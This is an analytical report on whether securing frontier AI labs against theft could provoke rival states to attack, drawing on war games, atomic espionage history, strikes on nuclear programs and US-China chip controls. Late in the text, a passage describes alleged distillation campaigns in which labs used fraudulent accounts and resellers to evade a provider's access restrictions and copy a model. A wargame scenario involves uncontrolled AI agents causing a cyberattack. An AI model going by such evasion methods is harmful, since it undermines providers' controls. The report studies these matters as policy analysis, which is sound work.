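The likely consequences of an attack help explain why the overall estimate is low. According to the study, leaders might gamble on an attack if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. Leaders would find it hard to believe the second about firing missiles at a nuclear power, but much easier to believe it about hacking one. The study recommends dispersed, physically hardened and redundant data centers to make attacks less attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think such fortification would alarm rivals.

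Burdette and Demelash compare three scenarios and conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They reached this conclusion about preventive war in a May 2025 working paper and extended it to preventive attacks in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

This ranking counts against the critique of hardening, which concerns a lagging state that attacks to prevent a monopoly. The ranking is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, while a lagging state has to act on a forecast. Since theft can provoke the leader, preventing it removes one reason for the leader to attack, which is the likelier kind of attack. The leader might still attack to stop the rival's own research from ending the monopoly.

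Patell and Guest place the RAND estimate at the low end of published estimates and *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end, but the two estimate different things. Much of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect in *Superintelligence Strategy* would be covert hacking, far short of war. Delaney's guesses imply about a 42% chance that China would threaten or attack an American superintelligence project in some way, which is compatible with a low chance of war.

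Uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more or less likely to attack, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation. It might make the pressure to act especially strong, or discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or close the danger is. The paper also warns that the dangerous period could continue after one country has AGI, as others challenge its dominance.

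### Would advanced AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, whose 1995 model describes the commitment problem, argued in September 2025 that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he considers the two ways a country might escape nuclear retaliation, by destroying its enemy's weapons in a first strike or by building a perfect defense against them.

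Fearon thinks AGI could not reliably do either against a well-prepared opponent. Both tasks are very complex, and nobody can test a solution under real conditions. The defender can also use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver its weapons. So even a country with a huge AI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine a society from within.

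If he is right, a rival has less to lose from falling behind. In the earlier model of the rival's choice, that loss was 100, and the rival would lose 6 by striking. If its nuclear arsenal would protect it from the worst outcomes, the loss from falling behind might be 40. A strike after hardening would then be worth 3.7, less than the 6 the rival would lose by striking, so it would wait. Hardening could lead this rival to attack only if the rival put the loss from falling behind above about 65.

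But leaders act on what they think AI can do, and they may disagree with Fearon. Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection, points out that a state might attack because it feared its rival was about to achieve a disarming first strike, even if such a strike was not technically feasible. Brundage warns that a state in that position may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

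No one can realistically test a disarming strike, which supports both sides of the debate over whether leaders would attack. An American president could not be sure that the strike would work, and that is a strong reason not to try it. But the same uncertainty would leave Chinese leaders unsure whether their missiles and submarines were still safe.

Even so, a government worried about its nuclear weapons has less risky options than attacking. It can build more of them, hide them better or keep them ready to fire at shorter notice. An attack on a data center would make sense only if the government's leaders believed these measures would fail, and they would still face retaliation from a country with working nuclear weapons. Fear might be enough to cause an attack, but only if it were extreme.

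### Other ways a race could lead to war

Keeping missiles ready to fire at short notice is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, which would be preemption in the strict sense.

They describe other ways in which an AI race could make war more likely. As armed forces automate, leaders have less time to decide. A weaker state that was losing ground might let AI make its nuclear launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces.

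Most of these routes to war don't involve an attack on a lab, but theft defenses could still affect them. The models a military got from a lab would be less likely to have hidden weaknesses if the lab had kept intruders out. But if strong security left a weaker state further behind, that state might be more tempted to automate its nuclear forces.

A government that fears coming second might also rush its own AI development instead of attacking. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Each is then tempted to launch an unfinished system. The essay calls this "preemption", although it involves no attack. This possibility is another reason to doubt the critique of hardening, which holds that a rival shut out of the leader's models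 would turn to force.

### What players choose in games

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises simulate meetings of senior American security officials during an AI crisis. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, chosen for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge (Smith, Boudreaux et al., *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The participants need no preparation. They respond to a prepared scenario over two turns and recommend a course of action to the president.

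In one scenario that RAND ran four times, the United States suffers a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The exercise suggests how badly a government could respond if it blamed a rival for a training run that had failed by accident, although the scenario did not involve sabotage of a lab.

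RAND's *Infinite Potential*, reporting on another scenario called "Two Moonshots", describes players debating how it would harm American security if China reached AGI before an American company. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which fits Burdette and Demelash's view that belief in a lasting advantage makes leaders more aggressive. However, the players were American and were considering a race their own country might lose. They also often favored helping American labs with investment and looser energy rules.

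*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise the center ran in July 2026. Members of two House committees played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. In the scenario, which began in summer 2027, the agent targeted training data and model inputs as part of a wider cyber conflict. The exercise suggests that attacking a lab's data would be a natural extension of what China already does, but it can't show what Beijing would do once theft became impossible, because China carried out those past operations while American labs were fairly easy to steal from.

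The most alarming result comes from a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, in which the runners-up in a race to superintelligence regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players who start a war don't risk losing power or being killed, as real leaders do. The designers also decide how threatening the leading project looks, so they may build in much of the fear that drives players to fight.

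RAND is cautious about its own exercises. Girven describes the policy field they address as "still largely speculative", and Smith and colleagues say researchers will need many more runs of each scenario to judge which policies work best. Participants also play only the American side, so the exercises can't show whether a Chinese leader would turn from theft to sabotage after learning that his spies could no longer reach an American model.

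### Threats over Taiwan

A rival that wanted to stop the leader or get access to its technology could try threats before attacking. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is the obvious place for China to apply pressure.

*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a simulation, set in 2026, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power and riches. Within an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator's judgment is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would react, but it is plausible that denying China technology would lead it to put pressure on Taiwan.

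Without invading Taiwan, China could threaten a blockade or begin stopping and searching ships, and offer to end the pressure in return for chips, inspections or a pause in a training run. This might get China the access it could no longer get by stealing, which destroying a data center could not do. China could also increase or relax the pressure, operate close to its own coast, and present its actions as part of the old dispute over the island.

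With the same invented numbers as before, hardening can make a threat worthwhile well before it makes a missile strike worthwhile. Suppose a threat has a 30% chance of making the leader give in, which would spare the rival its whole expected loss from waiting. If the threat fails, the rival backs down, still faces that expected loss, and loses another 5 in trade and prestige. The expected loss from waiting is 8 when theft is easy and 18.5 after hardening. Compared with waiting, making the threat would leave the rival about 1 worse off when theft is easy but about 2 better off after hardening. A missile strike after hardening would still leave it about 15 worse off.

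Hardening may therefore be more likely to lead to coercion than to bombing. Coercion could still end in war, because a government whose threat has failed must either back down in public or carry it out. For example, a crisis over Taiwan could escalate into war even if neither side would have started one over a data center.

Such threats also have weaknesses. A blockade would cut off new chips but leave existing ones running, so it could not stop a training run already under way. The American government might also struggle to meet China's demands because, as Delaney notes, private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI. He expects Washington to take a more active role if China acts against American projects. And because China's claim to Taiwan has nothing to do with AI, it would be hard to tell how far improvements in lab security had contributed to a crisis.

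### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

If the Chinese government doesn't think AI could be decisive, it has little reason to threaten or attack anyone over it. The evidence on this is thin. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, says that researchers have done comparatively little rigorous work on how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China.

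In public, Chinese leaders and experts express ambition and concern more than fear of imminent defeat. Xi Jinping presented Beijing in a speech as the leader of a new global AI order, which CSIS interprets as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI. A commentary published by CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but also that AI's most serious risks cross borders and that the US and Chinese governments should discuss safety. A government can want to lead, or to avoid falling behind, without believing that the loser will be helpless.

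Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Mazarr sees no sign that leaders in either country expect a sudden, decisive shift. A government that thought AI would decide its future would presumably be hurrying to build it, so the lack of an all-out Chinese race is some evidence that China's leaders don't believe this. That evidence would be weaker if China were holding back only because it lacked chips. A government that feared an American breakthrough might also hide its fear to avoid looking weak or revealing its plans.

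American statements could convince Chinese leaders that winning the AI race would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If Chinese leaders came to believe this while American labs were closing off theft, two of the conditions for the critique of hardening would be met at the same time.

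The beliefs of Russia's leaders matter too. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies or games isolates the effect of theft defenses on the decision to attack. Burdette and Demelash's framework has no separate variable for theft, and the exercises did not compare an AI leader that was easy to steal from with one that was not. Katzke and Futerman come closest by giving reasons to expect an effect, but they do not measure it.

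Researchers could test this directly with people who have advised governments on security, ideally including Chinese participants. Everyone would read about the same foreign project, a few months from AGI. Researchers would tell one group that its country's spies could probably copy the model, and another that they could not. Participants would then choose among negotiation, faster research, covert sabotage, threats and open attack. A third group could read that the model was impossible to steal but that its owner had agreed to inspections, which would help separate the effect of being unable to copy the model from the effect of being unable to monitor the project. If the first two groups made similar choices, the critique of hardening would lose much of its support.

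## What do atomic espionage and the early preventive-war debate show?

The early nuclear age is a rough substitute for an experiment on whether defenses against theft make leaders more willing to attack. The Soviet Union stole atomic secrets from the United States, and some Americans argued for years that their country should attack before the Soviets could build an arsenal.

### What Soviet spies took

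The Manhattan Project, an American program with Britain as junior partner, built the first atomic bombs in 1945. Soviet intelligence learned early that a bomb was possible because it had a copy of the Maud Report, a British scientific committee's study that reached that conclusion. The historian David Holloway names the British official John Cairncross as almost certainly the source of the copy in *Stalin and the Bomb*, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. The report helped persuade Stalin to resume nuclear research in 1942, even though German armies were advancing into his country.

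Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Fortune (2023) reports that he gave Soviet intelligence theoretical calculations needed to build one. David Greenglass and the young scientist Theodore Hall also spied there. Britain's security service knew that Fuchs was anti-Nazi but had no reliable evidence that he was a communist, so vetting did not stop him.

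Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. He suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and they did the work independently, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York account of Holloway's findings (1995). The first Soviet bomb used the design that Fuchs had passed on, as a review of *Stalin and the Bomb* notes. In this design, conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction starts.

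### How much time the theft saved

Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb under Kurchatov, said the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). A history on the website Weapons and Warfare gives the same range for the contribution of Fuchs and Hall. Flerov had reason to play down the spies' help, but his colleagues proved their ability in 1951, when they tested an improved bomb half the weight of the one dropped on Nagasaki and twice as powerful.

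The theft saved so little time because building a bomb takes more than a design. Flerov pointed out that the Soviets still had to make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves, and they were also short of uranium. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* records that, even with the spies' help, they tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949, twenty months after their own target date. They did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until that November, or for a third until the end of December. A state that stole an AI model but lacked chips would be in a similar position.

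### A test that came years early

The Soviet test still surprised Washington. In 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 its analysts doubted that the Soviets would have a bomb before 1953 and thought one before 1951 almost impossible. The CIA's history of these forecasts concludes that further analysis made them more precise but less accurate.

Scientists' forecasts were little better. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate that the Soviets would have an atomic bomb in about 1951. In 1948, the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton said they would need until at least 1952 and that he wouldn't be surprised if they took until 1970.

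If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, they would have tested between August 1950 and August 1951 without it. That range fits the 1946 forecast but not the more confident 1947 forecast. Theft therefore explains part of the surprise, and analysts' low opinion of Soviet industry and science probably explains much of the rest.

### The American debate on preventive war

Some Americans had wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested between 1945 and 1948 that the West should be ready to fight the Soviet Union to bring it into a world government, though scholars still dispute what he meant. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly favored a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he proposed only a conditional threat, meant to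 avoid war. On that reading, he was advocating coercion, with war only if the Soviets refused.

Inside the government, the idea of preventive war came mainly from military officers. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces it to the belief that no defense could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy them before they took off. In December 1947 a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States be ready to strike "before a potential enemy can inflict significant damage upon us". The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the relevant paragraphs for President Truman to consider. Truman, who later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace, never adopted the idea as policy.

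The Soviet atomic test in 1949 made the debate over preventive war more urgent. In April 1950 officials sent Truman NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, which warned that the Soviets would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years. The review rejected preventive war and called for a rapid military buildup.

The most public calls for war came that August, two months after the Korean War began. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, said in Boston that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, gave an interview recommending a preventive attack, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him.

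Anderson had argued for years that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building forces meant to eventually destroy America, and that attacking those forces is therefore self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same argument to defend sabotaging a bid for AI dominance.

The idea of preventive war survived into Dwight Eisenhower's presidency. According to Gilbert's radio commentary *Preempt or Prevent*, a committee under the retired general James Doolittle considered it in 1953. Eisenhower was readier than Truman to consider using nuclear weapons in Korea, but historians generally agree that he rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. The hydrogen bomb increased his doubts. Holloway writes that Eisenhower told Soviet leaders at a 1955 summit that a country using modern weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself".

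### Why the United States did not attack

An attack would probably not have worked. The American arsenal grew slowly at first, and a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. According to Gentile, the committee expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and perhaps to strengthen the Soviet people's will to fight.

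The Soviets could also have retaliated without an atomic bomb, because the Red Army could overrun much of Western Europe. The war plan the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 assumed that bombing would not stop the Soviet advance. The United States and its allies would have had to hold Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back into Europe, as they had in the Second World War.

Many American leaders also thought that starting a war was wrong. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's archives, calls this probably the most important reason they held back. It is hard to tell how much moral objections mattered compared with military doubts, because both were reasons not to attack.

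Poor intelligence probably also helped prevent an attack. Leaders who believed in 1947 that the monopoly would last until about 1953 had no urgent reason to use it. If they had known that it would last less than two more years, the advocates of attack would have had a stronger argument, but the error came to light only after the Soviets had the bomb.

With hindsight, the case for attacking looks even worse. VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006), taken from *Ethical Realism*, points out that the Soviet Union was always much weaker than it seemed and eventually collapsed on its own. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war thought dominance was achievable or safe.

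### Whether theft made war more or less likely

According to the critique of hardening, a rival that is shut out will consider attacking. In the 1940s, however, the leader, the United States, debated a preventive attack because its nuclear monopoly was ending. Burdette and Demelash expect the same pattern for AGI, and a leader might have the same motive to strike a rival that stole its AI models.

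Soviet espionage could have affected that motive in opposite ways. It shortened the American monopoly by a year or two, which left less time for an attack. The extra time would have been dangerous, since the Korean War began in June 1950 and China entered it that autumn. Without the spies, American leaders might have faced both events with a larger arsenal and a Soviet Union that still had no bomb.

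But the early test also frightened Americans. It prompted the work that became NSC-68 and strengthened the push for the hydrogen bomb, whose development Truman announced in January 1950. Matthews and Anderson made their public appeals after the test, but it is unclear how much the test contributed to them, because the Korean War had also alarmed Americans.

American officials also learned of the theft too late to retaliate for it. The British arrested Fuchs in February 1950, after the Soviets had tested their bomb. If American officials had caught him in 1945, they could have tightened security, but they would have had little reason to start a war over calculations that the Soviets could not yet use.

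The theft may also have made China a little readier to fight in Korea. When Chinese leaders debated whether to enter the war, those in favor argued that their Soviet ally's bomb would deter the United States from using its own. Espionage probably didn't cause the war, since Holloway thinks the bomb mattered less than the Chinese Revolution in Stalin's decision to support North Korea's attack.

### Would tighter secrecy have changed Soviet behavior?

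Before Hiroshima, Soviet leaders made surprisingly little use of what their spies told them. They knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no need to hurry, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the intelligence was a trick to make the Soviets waste resources. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," he told an intelligence adviser, according to a review of Holloway's book in The Independent.

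The destruction of Hiroshima removed that doubt. Two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee under Beria and turned a small project into a crash program. The attack had revealed the most important secret, that a bomb would work, and no security system could have protected it.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred during the war that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from American journals. An AI lab that suddenly stopped publishing could alert a rival in the same way.

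Tighter secrecy would probably have delayed the first Soviet test without changing the decision to build a bomb. It might also have prolonged Stalin's behavior during the American nuclear monopoly, as Holloway describes it. Stalin feared that the United States would use its bomb to pressure him, so he became more stubborn in negotiations to avoid looking weak. This made relations worse, but he was also careful to avoid a major war.

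The Soviet response to the American nuclear monopoly is some evidence against the critique, since the Soviet Union was frightened but began a crash program rather than launching a strike. But Stalin had no practical way to stop the American program. He also wasn't completely shut out, because his spies had already supplied a working design. A Chinese government without access to American models could have stronger reasons to attack and would have more ways to do it.

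### Attacks on other nuclear programs

The best example of one competitor attacking another's project comes from the Second World War. Britain and the United States sabotaged and bombed a plant in occupied Norway that supplied German scientists with heavy water, a material for reactors. The Allies were building their own bomb because they feared a German one. Out of this fear, they attacked a competitor that had largely given up, since Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build a bomb. The decision to attack was easy because the Allies were already at war with Germany.

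Most later attackers were ahead of the program they targeted, as the table shows. The table draws largely on Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

| Date | Attacker or planner | Target | Result | Attacker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in Norway | Production set back, a shipment sunk | Building its own bomb |
| 1963–64 | United States | China's program | Plans, no attack | Ahead |
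| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona complex | Plans, no attack | Behind |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq's Osirak reactor | Reactor destroyed | Ahead |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's Kahuta plant | Plans, one approved and called off | Ahead |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria's al Kibar reactor | Heavy damage | Ahead |
| 2025–26 | Israel and the United States | Iran's program | Repeated strikes | Ahead |

Egypt's plan comes closest to the case the critique describes, because a state without the bomb considered attacking a rival that was close to having one. But the plan was part of a wider crisis, and nothing suggests that better Israeli protection of nuclear secrets provoked it.

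Even a leader worried enough to consider attacking a rival's nuclear program may hold back, as the American plans against China show. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs those plans from declassified documents. John F. Kennedy mused about sending an unmarked plane to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. In July 1963 he had an envoy ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

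American officials then considered acting without him. They discussed an airborne raid by Taiwanese commandos, but Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

The plans lost support partly because officials examined the threat more closely. Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in East Asia. In the earlier model of the rival's choice, his conclusion reduced the expected loss from waiting. President Lyndon Johnson also faced an election and didn't want a war with China. China tested its bomb on October 16, 1964, and afterwards behaved far more cautiously than Kennedy had feared.

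Analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium and suspected that a site at Baotou held the reactor. The test revealed that the bomb contained enriched uranium, some of it from a plant at Lanzhou. A raid that concentrated on Baotou could have started a war and left the more important Lanzhou plant running.

Kennedy seriously considered attacking China, which was much weaker than the Soviet Union and had no bomb to retaliate with. That casts doubt on how firmly moral objections had restrained Washington earlier, although an essay on Bunk contends that the leading figures of American foreign policy in the Cold War, including Kennedy's administration, saw preventive war as fundamentally un-American.

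Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 faced fewer obstacles. Each country depended on one main facility, and neither was close to having a weapon. President George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he thought a strike without warning would bring a severe political backlash. Israel then bombed it alone.

Iran was a harder target. Fuhrmann, writing before the recent attacks, listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. Israel and the United States still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war followed in 2026. Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026) notes that such attacks are not new. Spreading a program over several sites makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it didn't deter attackers who felt threatened enough and had much stronger forces.

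### What the data on attacks show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and analyzed these decisions statistically.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that perceived threat matters most in whether a state attacks. States are more likely to attack if they believe the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively once it has them. Earlier violent conflict between the two countries strongly predicted an attack, and other researchers reproduced that result from the original data and code. Fuhrmann adds that every program attacked before its owner had the bomb belonged to a non-democratic state.

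Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear programs. That should worry anyone who relies on deterrence to protect data centers, but nearly all the targets lacked nuclear weapons and could do only limited harm in return. Even against such targets, Fuhrmann thinks the likely consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994.

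Applied loosely to AI, this record makes an American attack on a Chinese project look more likely than the reverse, because the United States is the stronger military power and China is authoritarian. Their war in Korea would raise the risk in both directions. But the dataset doesn't measure whether a state could steal its rival's technology, so it can't show whether losing that option makes an attack more likely.

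Governments have targeted scientists as well as buildings. Another dataset, described in an article from Georgia Tech, covers scientists whom foreign governments captured, threatened, injured or killed to keep weapons of mass destruction from an adversary. At least four countries targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programs. If a lab protected its files well, the people who know how to train its models could become more attractive targets.

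### Where bombs and AI differ

Even with a stolen bomb design, the Soviets needed years to produce the plutonium. Model weights are a finished product, so a thief with enough chips could use them almost at once. Stealing them could therefore bring a rival to parity much faster than Fuchs's spying did, and give the leader much less time to respond.

Stolen AI technology would also lose its value sooner than stolen atomic secrets did. The bomb design used on Nagasaki in 1945 still gave the Soviet Union a formidable weapon in 1949, whereas an AI rival would have to keep stealing to keep up.

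Soviet leaders doubted their spies' reports until the United States destroyed Hiroshima, which made the bomb's power undeniable. AI may never have a comparable public demonstration. If it improves gradually and labs keep their best systems private, a rival may go on underestimating those systems, as Beria did the bomb, or become alarmed over a breakthrough that never happened.

Destroying a single site would also do less lasting harm to an AI project than to a nuclear project such as Iraq's Osirak reactor, because a lab could restore its weights from a backup.

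The largest difference between then and now is the risk of retaliation. Truman could consider attacking a country that had no nuclear weapons, and he still held back. Today the United States and China could each answer an attack with hundreds of warheads.

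## How has China responded to being denied US technology?

Most states that attacked a nuclear program were ahead of the country they attacked, so those cases offer little guidance on how a lagging state behaves when it loses access to its rival's technology. China has been in that position several times since 2011. It could respond by building the technology at home, evading the rules to buy it, spying, retaliating through trade, or turning to sabotage or force. Critics of hardening fear only sabotage or force.

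### A space station and two supercomputers

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without specific permission. Chinese officials had said in 2007 that they hoped to join the International Space Station, and the law ended that hope. China built its own station, launching the core module in April 2021 and finishing the three-module structure in late 2022. The law didn't cause this, since the Chinese government had approved the project in 2010. China also looked for other partners and, with the United Nations, offered countries room for experiments on board.

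Spying also continued. In November 2011, intruders using Chinese internet addresses took over privileged accounts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Hackers had been breaking into NASA for years, so it would be wrong to blame the law for this break-in.

The second case began in February 2015, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions that it believed were helping to develop nuclear weapons. Intel could no longer supply the chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast and ran on Chinese-designed processors.

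Chinese engineers had already been developing the Sunway chips for about a decade when the ban took effect, so the chips are weak evidence for the common view that it backfired. Tianhe-2 is a better test, because its engineers had planned to use Intel's chips. The ban forced them to design a domestic replacement, which delayed the upgrade by two or three years.

Chinese supercomputing centers later stopped entering their newest machines in the public ranking of the world's fastest computers. Outside experts believe China had at least two machines by 2021 that would have been at or near the top. A state that expects further bans has good reason to hide what it has built, which makes its progress harder for the leading state to judge.

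### Controls on AI chips since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration blocked sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and Washington banned those a year later. The Trump administration restricted another slower chip, the H20, in April 2025, then relented that summer. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

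China had been preparing for restrictions on US technology. In May 2018, Xi Jinping told scientists that a country can't get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. The government had set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and it added a second of 204 billion in 2019. The third, in May 2024, was 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than American officials had expected under US export controls.

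Investors seem to think new restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. Shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose as much as 9% when Washington tightened the rules in November 2026, while shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6%, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also kept getting American chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips over about eight months.

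Renting chips abroad was a bigger loophole than smuggling them, and much of it was legal. A Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in a foreign data center without importing any. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by NDTV Profit, had forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

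The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models. The study found numerical patterns that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

The Commerce Department moved against both routes on November 16, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to ship advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centers taken together, so a company can't avoid it by renting a little in each. The rule also requires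 licenses for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

### Copying models by asking them questions

Chinese developers have also allegedly found a way around American companies' refusal to give them access to models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on the answers. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

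The labs bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind a response step by step, and also had it grade answers, producing grades that can be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

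Anthropic is an interested party, since it supports export controls and presents the campaigns as proof that the controls are needed. Its critics had a stronger case in July 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. Moonshot credited its own changes to the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. Kratsios and Moonshot could both be partly right, because a lab can copy some abilities and develop others itself.

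In their warning of September 8, 2026, the American agencies went further than Anthropic had, naming six Chinese companies and saying they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" since at least late 2024. China's Commerce Ministry replied that Washington was using the issue as a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

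Conventional theft of secrets is harder to link to the controls. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who founded a Chinese AI company while still working there, took more than 2,000 pages of Google's trade secrets. He was convicted in January 2026 and sentenced to a year in jail that September, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors dated his first uploads to May 2022, five months before the first broad chip controls. A judge acquitted him of economic espionage because there was too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government, according to 72news.ru's *США ввели санкции против пяти китайских компаний из-за кражи секретов Google* (2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting. On the public evidence, he seems to have stolen for his own business.

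### Retaliation with minerals

At first China had little to retaliate with. It complained to the World Trade Organization about the 2022 controls and in May 2023 barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. Then it began to restrict exports of minerals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
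| July–August 2023 | Chip controls in force, with allies adding their own | Requires licenses to export gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Expands chip controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day later |
| April 2025 | Imposes broad tariffs | Requires licenses for seven rare earth elements |
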